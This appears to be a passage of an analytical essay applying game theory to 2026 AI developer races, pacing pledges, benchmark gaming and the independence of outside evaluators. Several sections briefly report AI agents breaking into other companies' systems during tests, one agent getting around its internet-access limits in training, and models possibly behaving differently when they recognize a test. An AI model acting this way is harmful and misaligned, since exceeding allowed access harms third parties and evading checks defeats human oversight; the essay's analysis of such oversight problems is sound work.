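Evidence from other games only partly supports this prediction. GPT-5-mini's nearly perfect auction bids fit it well, but most of the other models that Shah and colleagues tested bid too little in second-price auctions, even though textbooks routinely teach the correct bid. In the prisoner's dilemma, which may be the best-known game of all, models range from almost constant escalation to frequent restraint.

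A model that followed the textbook perfectly would still not show restraint. It would avoid the extra waste caused by human mistakes, but not the waste caused by each side's incentive to compete.

### What a simulated player can stand for

These results are most directly useful for predicting how software agents that run on the tested models will behave. If a company lets a model negotiate for it, that model's record in similar games is evidence about the agent itself. The evidence is strongest when the model version, instructions and likely opponents match those in the tests. But an agent may also have a memory, tools and a long list of instructions, none of which Affonso's short prompts included.

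Using a model to represent an organization requires a much larger assumption. A company's decision may result from arguments among managers, investors and staff, who have different interests and may lose their jobs or savings if it goes wrong. A model playing the company produces its move from a description of the situation and has no money at stake. It may repeat what people have written about how companies behave, accurate or not.

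Simulations can still help researchers find gaps in a set of rules or choose which version to try on people. For example, researchers could have several language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race with and without shared harm, and check whether the models' choices shift in the same direction. A consistent result would be a reason to run the experiment with people, though it would not show how often people or companies would take the risk.

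When models compete against people, the outcome also depends on what people expect from the models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, because each player has a reason to guess below the average.

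The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two models, ChatGPT and Claude. Those who picked 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well or to cooperate. But both models picked 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, since any number below 50 would have won. By contrast, the people in the Blotto tournaments hardly changed their entries when models joined.

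## How far the findings carry over to AI developers

Winning the race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment was worth £2. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, The National Law Review's analysis of the company's filing to go public.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and at that rate these obligations equal about 13 years of revenue. A company that has to grow to pay its bills loses more by being the only one to slow down, and that loss had a large effect on whether players held back in both the theory and the repeated-game experiments. Anthropic can still afford a short delay, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand.

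Companies also decide as groups, whereas most players in the games above were individuals. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups generally compete harder. They attributed this to greater greed, because members can encourage one another to take the larger payoff, and to greater fear, because members tend to trust another group less than they would a single person. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed later experiments and concluded that groups usually come closer than individuals to what game theory predicts for selfish players.

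In a prisoner's dilemma, players who behave more as the theory predicts escalate more. In a lottery contest, such players spend less than most people do, which fits the experiment in which pairs who exchanged messages before bidding spent less than individuals. A company may therefore make fewer costly mistakes than a volunteer in an experiment and still be less willing to hold back alone. That is an inference from small groups, mostly of students, who had no shareholders, managers or regulators to answer to.

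Developers have more practice than most volunteers, and they face the same few rivals year after year. Practice made people hold back more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas when another round was likely. But a developer may come to think that one model will settle the contest. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI (recursive self-improvement), and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this may expect a last round, after which nobody can punish an escalation.

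| Feature | In most of the experiments | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A few dollars or pounds | Billions of dollars, and possibly the company's survival |
| Who decides | One person | Managers, investors and staff with different interests |
| Rivals' moves | Often visible after each round | Launches are visible, training mostly isn't |
| What counts as restraint | Fixed by the rules | In dispute |
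| Who suffers from a failure | The players | Rivals and the public too |

AI developers are closer to the players in the race models than to those in the race experiment, because one developer's setback can hurt the others. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. That gives each developer some reason to care how careful the others are. But the filing is about losses to Anthropic's business. Harm to everyone else affects the company's payoff only through lawsuits, rules and reputation, unless its leaders care about the harm for its own sake.

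### Four explanations for slowing down

In 2026, several developers delayed or paused some of their work, or promised to. These episodes are the closest thing to direct evidence about which game the companies are playing, but each has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep going even when rivals slow down, unless a rule binds everyone |
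| Stag hunt | Look for proof that rivals are holding back, and slow down once it has it |
| Self-interest after an incident | Slow down after its own failures, for as long as repairs take |
| Publicity | Announce steps that cost little or that nobody can check |

A public call for binding industry-wide rules is compatible with all four, so the companies' actions matter more than their statements.

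### From February to August

Until 24 February, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits both games, and it fits Jervis's emphasis on the loss from holding back alone, since a company with a long lead can pause for a while and still be ahead.

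Over the same months, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in October that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic made a real sacrifice without any promise from its rivals, which a simple prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict. However, the estimate is the company's own, and a developer that delays a release can still use the model for research. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The critic first objected in June that a company would never have to keep such a pledge, because one rival would always refuse.

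In July, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

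John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. A player in a stag hunt would reason the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race in which no individual actor is willing to stop alone, which would be true in either game. The signers gave up little, and the statement asks for the ability to slow down without committing any company to use it.

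OpenAI first paused after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Pausing after an accident and resuming shortly before a launch fits self-interest well, though a company that cared about the public would also pause to repair a fault.

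### September's essay and the replies

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary safety pause with rival developers. OpenAI was short of computing capacity at the time and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use some of the chips freed by the pause to serve paying customers. The shortage makes Altman's proposal weaker evidence of a willingness to sacrifice, though it doesn't show that he was insincere.

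Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarizes its proposal in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz concludes from the stock-market filing that Anthropic won't do the rest unless the whole industry does.

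Altman agreed within two days. He accepted that putting more weight on safety would have drawbacks but said it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman also backed shared standards and independent auditors, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, since Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

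Developers all have a reason to sound peaceful, like the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model. Altman's agreement would therefore be informative only if a company that planned to race would have answered differently.

OpenAI paused again later that month. One of its agents had got around limits on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot, and others had entered government websites without permission. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, describes these breaches as the direct background to the pause. This time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in general, not just the run that had failed. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest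 AI model*. Around 1 December, Webtekno reported it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended.

Rivals kept launching models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) that Google announced its new flagship on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Most of the work on a model comes before its launch, so a launch within days of a rival's pause can't be a response to it, even though players in a prisoner's dilemma would behave like this when a competitor stops. Any change in the pace of training that autumn would show up in launches only months later, if at all.

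An incident doesn't always lead to a pause either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their AI systems between July and September, according to KTVU. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, and it announced its new flagship twelve days later. Disclosures were so frequent that almost any pause that autumn would have followed one.

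### Six weeks without an incident

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei's two main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions. He wrote that no incident prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

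The company also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei calls the rule experimental and presents it as a small first step toward a speed limit. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, and a government power to halt models that have become too powerful to contain easily. The company's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require.

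How far a six-week delay sets a developer back depends on the speed of the race. Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now brings as much progress as twelve weeks did then. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, which Tech Trenches quotes, gives about 8 to 18 weeks. But Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, and its staff could keep improving its existing models.

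A simple prisoner's dilemma does not easily explain why Anthropic would accept a delay that sets it back without a commitment from anyone else, but the delay makes sense if it benefits Anthropic itself. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would wipe out a lead of 6 to 12 months, which is the most that Amodei says US developers usually have over Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of such a lead. On average, the delay would save more of the lead than it used up if it lowered the chance of a theft by more than that many percentage points. A company with no interest in anyone else's safety might choose to delay for that reason.

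The timing also fits a stag hunt, since OpenAI had publicly stopped some of its training a few weeks before Anthropic disclosed its delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount. But a contestant with no wish for joint restraint can still ease off when a rival slows down, as in the two-player lottery contest. When several rivals in that contest cut back, the best reply can be to spend more, so a response like Anthropic's would be better evidence of its preferences if Google and the others had slowed down too.

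Amodei offers a further explanation, which he calls the Race to the Top. He says that candidates often join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works, a company that holds back alone loses less than it seems to, because it gains talent and customers that make up for part of the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a cool dynamic but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, which leads its competitors to race.

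### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside will see when pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself when the work is good enough. The same objection applies to the 14-day wait, which exempts research on safety, security and alignment. Anthropic decides which work counts as that research and which counts as capabilities work, and the essay does not provide for anyone to check which jobs used the new model.

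One commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the delay might be a natural gap while the company finishes models it has already pretrained. Another, Jacob Young, replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Both could be right, because a company can truthfully say it delayed one stage of work even if it had little need to do that work that month.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October is better evidence than the essay. In it, the company reported delaying pretraining of a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A false statement to investors carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the filing doesn't confirm everything in the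 essay, because Anthropic gave protecting the weights as the purpose of the delay, and Amodei added alignment five weeks later.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the filing disclosed that four AI models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning. The filing lists the pretraining delay separately, which is consistent with Amodei's account that no incident caused it, though the incidents may still have made the company more cautious in general.

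Anthropic told investors in the same IPO filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race toward AI that acts more independently, even though it admits that safety work may not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, though the share price is weak evidence of what six weeks costs. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches takes the rise that morning as a sign that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, which would support the publicity explanation. But investors had known since October about a delay of more than a month. The shares had also fallen the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day because the index provider MSCI was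 adding the company to its global indexes.

Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come close to product launches and financing. The first essay came ten days before a launch and the second eleven days after the company's shares began trading. But this could easily be chance, because Anthropic had so many such events that autumn. It released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed publicly on 26 October and listed on 19 November. About three-quarters of the days from September through November fall within eleven days of at least one of these events.

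A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress is more revealing. Politico reported on it in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. In his essay, Amodei asks for stronger powers and says that states should be free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind, since one of its policy staff said soon after the leak that the company would revise the part on state rules. But until Anthropic backs the text of a stronger bill, the essay and the draft suggest different preferences.

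### The statement from OpenAI

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safeguards improve. They also said that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had not known whether other developers kept to comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarizes their argument that common standards would let a company be careful without losing ground.

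This complaint fits a stag hunt in which one hunter waited for the stag alone. A player in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too, since both would like their rivals to face the same limits. We could tell the two apart by seeing whether OpenAI kept to a standard once it knew that the others were doing so, but nobody has yet put such a standard in place.

The proposal also shows how hard it is to define restraint. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. It suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared thresholds in an essay on 22 November. According to Webtekno, he concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before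 it answers. The supporting data come from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't check them. Altman and Brockman did not name a body to enforce the limits. Developers have not yet agreed on a unit of measurement, and groups in the shared-resource experiments had trouble using fines until they had agreed on a limit.

### Obstacles to an agreement

AI companies that wanted to slow down together might break the law by agreeing to do so. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay new products could count as one. Good intentions are a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.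 The Supreme Court held that a group can't defend such a rule by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

An agreement on how to test models would probably be safer than one on when to train them, because it leaves companies free to compete on speed. A company can delay a model on its own without any agreement. A law that sets the pace for everyone would largely avoid the problem, which is one reason for developers to ask for legislation. If the authority can detect violations, such a law would also remove the need for rivals to trust each other, as a penalty on every escalation does in the prisoner's dilemma.

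A US law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start at home and seek international coordination later. How long the US could act alone depends on its lead. If a wait of 60 to 90 days set US developers back by its full length with every new generation of models, and Chinese developers lost no time, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone after two to six generations. The actual loss should be smaller, because US developers would keep using their previous models during the wait. Chinese companies also learn partly by training on the output of American models, so slower American progress might slow them too.

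Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means. He supports three bills on exports of AI chips and related technology, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. At the end of November, lawmakers were trying to include all three in a defense bill. If the controls work, US developers lose less by slowing down first. But Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to hardware, so China may see the controls as a threat, as in Jervis's security dilemma. In September, the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could at least reduce false alarms.

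President Trump has opposed limits on the pace of AI. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), although he also signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. The Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Those results and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely, according to the Business Times, but Trump could still veto one.

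### When slowing down does harm

Some people who worry about AI's risks also think that slowing down can do harm. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty. Delay postpones those benefits, and some people who would have benefited will die before they arrive. In Gan's model of a common rule, with its threshold of 0.25% a month, a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.35% of cumulative risk. Expecting AI to cure major diseases soon would raise that threshold, and counting the deaths of people outside the industry in a catastrophe would lower it.

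Altman and Brockman add that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Rules can weaken that competition even when they apply equally. Amodei's law would cover only developers at or near the frontier. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion from its listing, can easily afford government tests and a wait of two or three months, while a smaller company trying to catch up would face the same costs with a fraction of the money. The blog also cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who called the September plan unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI. Established companies may have a selfish reason to support pacing, which would not make the policy wrong but makes their support weaker evidence that it is right.

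RogerDearnaley's comment puts rough numbers on the argument that a careful developer should stay in front. In its example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic races and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the chance of a good outcome is 67%, compared with 60% if it drops out. On these numbers, stopping while rivals continue would be a mistake even for a company that cared only about safety.

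The calculation leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects the other developers. If it makes all the developers hurry, and so lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 7 percentage points whoever wins, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race. Its leaders have an obvious interest in believing that the effect is smaller. The 80% and 60% are one commenter's guesses, and a rival that trusted its own methods more would swap them and conclude that it had to keep going itself.

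## How far the findings carry over to AI evaluators

A rival's restraint is easier to trust when an outsider can check it, but competition can also make such checks less reliable, because developers compete for high scores on public tests and evaluators compete for clients, access and attention. For evaluators, restraint means refusing to lower their standards to win work.

### Tuning to the test

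A benchmark is a set of tasks that people use to compare models. Suppose two equally good models have the same score, and their developers share customers worth 100. Either developer can spend 5 on training aimed at the benchmark's style of question, which raises the score without making the model more useful. If only one does this, it attracts 70% of the customers and ends up with 65 after the expense, while its rival gets 30. If both do it, they split the customers evenly and get 45 each, compared with 50 each if neither does. Each developer earns more by training for the benchmark whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

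Customers lose too, because tuning rarely helps every model equally. If tuning adds 2 points to a model that should score 72 and 6 points to one that should score 70, the weaker model scores higher, 76 to 74. A developer with a better product then has no convincing way to prove that it is better.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They collected about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models. They found that a few developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by university labs.

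A developer can raise its model's rank without improving the model by submitting several identical copies and publishing only the highest score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size would be expected by chance. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

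Versions that really differ offer more to choose from, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Developers whose models appear more often on the site also collect more of its questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 30%. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on Arena-style questions, and the version whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The two versions scored 66.5% and 65.9% on a general knowledge exam, so the improvement didn't carry over.

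The experiment shows how much a developer could gain by tuning, but it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI did so. Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

### Broken tasks and repeated tests

Scores can mislead even if nobody tunes models to the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI dropped this popular programming benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its tasks in training. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

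OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after the audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed 200 of them. A separate review, with five software engineers on each task, identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct programs for missing details that weren't in the instructions, and others accept incomplete programs.

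If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have been weak, or the model may have happened to meet an unstated requirement or reproduced a solution from its training data. The audit mostly found mistakes by the people who built the benchmark, so it is poor evidence of tuning. OpenAI also has an interest in which benchmarks people use, although the engineers' reviews make it harder to dismiss the result as self-serving.

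Repeated testing can also weaken a safety test, even when the developer means well. Suppose a test passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, and a developer keeps adjusting its model until a version passes. If the developer tries ten versions that are all still dangerous, and the test's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. An outside evaluator with tests that the developer has never seen could reduce this problem, provided the evaluator has no reason to be lenient.

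### When clients choose who judges them

Suppose two evaluators sell safety reviews to developers. If both are strict, the public trusts the reviews, and developers pay 100 for them in total. If one evaluator softens its standards, it wins 80% of the work, but the public trusts the reviews less and the total falls to 80. If both soften, the total falls to 40. The table shows what an evaluator earns.

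| | Rival stays strict | Rival softens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay strict | 50 | 16 |
| Soften | 64 | 20 |

Each evaluator does better by softening, whether the other softens or stays strict, but both would rather both stay strict than both soften. If only one softens, the strict evaluator loses most of its clients to the lenient one and still suffers from the public's doubts.

Evaluators would not be tempted to soften if clients could not choose between them. If a lottery divided the work equally, an evaluator that softened alone would earn 40 instead of 64, less than the 50 it could earn by staying strict. Checking the reviews could also work. If an evaluator caught being soft lost all its fees, a chance of being caught above about 22% would make strictness the better choice whatever the rival did.

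Credit rating agencies have faced this problem for decades, because the companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modeled it in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). An agency in their model can attract business by understating risk, but it loses future income if investors find out. Issuers can buy only the most favorable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can make ratings less useful than a monopoly would, because issuers can turn to a second agency. Agencies also inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors take ratings at face value and fewer defaults expose a bad rating.

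Shopping around for ratings does harm even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a bad bond for a good one. An issuer that takes a bad bond to three agencies and publishes the best rating has a 27% chance of getting a good one. Bolton and his coauthors propose that issuers pay before they learn the rating, that every rating become public, and that regulators oversee the methods. Singh and colleagues similarly propose requiring developers to publish every score on Chatbot Arena.

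Evidence from real ratings is mixed. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as the agency Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. But Neil Doherty and colleagues found in 2012 that when Standard & Poor's began rating insurers, it applied stricter standards than the established agency. So a new evaluator can compete by being tougher if good clients want a rating that weaker clients couldn't get.

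### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. The state required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

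The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. Under that system, a random draw assigned auditors to plants, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically differ.

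Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system didn't work only by attracting more honest people. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how well any one of them would work alone. Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear a regulator, and an honest report gives a plant less reason to clean up if nobody acts on it.

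### Arrangements in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei has since included embedded evaluators and auditing among the principles he wants in a law.

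Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A lenient report could therefore protect Accenture's joint business with Anthropic as well as its evaluation fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Accenture's position is risky for the same reason, although the comparison is not evidence that its work is poor.

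Anthropic later gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, access close to that of its own risk staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need permission to publish. An evaluator that hopes to move up may want to avoid upsetting the company, although nobody has shown that this has changed a report.

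OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Their access is narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve a team's members and choose which employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements are worthwhile but fall well short of giving employee-like access. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

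The agreements do protect some independence. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said, Apollo can report the refusal.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September mentions "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

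| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | METR, though developers give it some free computing |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified |
| California's law | The developer, if it uses one | Not specified |

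Under all of the 2026 arrangements, the developer still chooses its evaluator. METR refuses payment, but this solves only part of the problem because it still needs access to developers' models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR says that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. A central fund would not remove that incentive unless somebody other than the developer also controlled access.

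A law could do that, but NPR reported in September that no law required outside evaluations. The EU's AI Act only recommends them. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code of practice accompanying the act calls for independent assessments in some situations, but developers can choose whether to sign it.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen organizations in the world do this work. An embedded team also needs time to learn a company's systems, and developers worry that the team will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

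Measurements are also harder to repeat with AI models. Engineers in Gujarat could put another instrument in the same chimney, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. Test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in other settings, and a model may act differently if it recognizes a test. A second team could still rerun some of the first team's tests and reread its records, which would catch careless work or softened findings even if both teams used an imperfect method.

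### Have evaluators softened their standards?

Direct evidence that AI evaluators lower their standards to compete with one another is thin. The reported cases mostly concern pressure from developers.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release and got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard cited by NPR. SecureBio narrowed its evaluation and disclosed the shortfall. Accepting poor terms is different from softening a conclusion, and there are no reports that SecureBio accepted them to beat another evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

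METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, came closer to describing a change in their own judgment. After investigating OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. Reuters reports that their decisions in drafting and redacting it reflected a concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Their concern was about access for evaluators in general, so this isn't clear evidence of competition among evaluators either.

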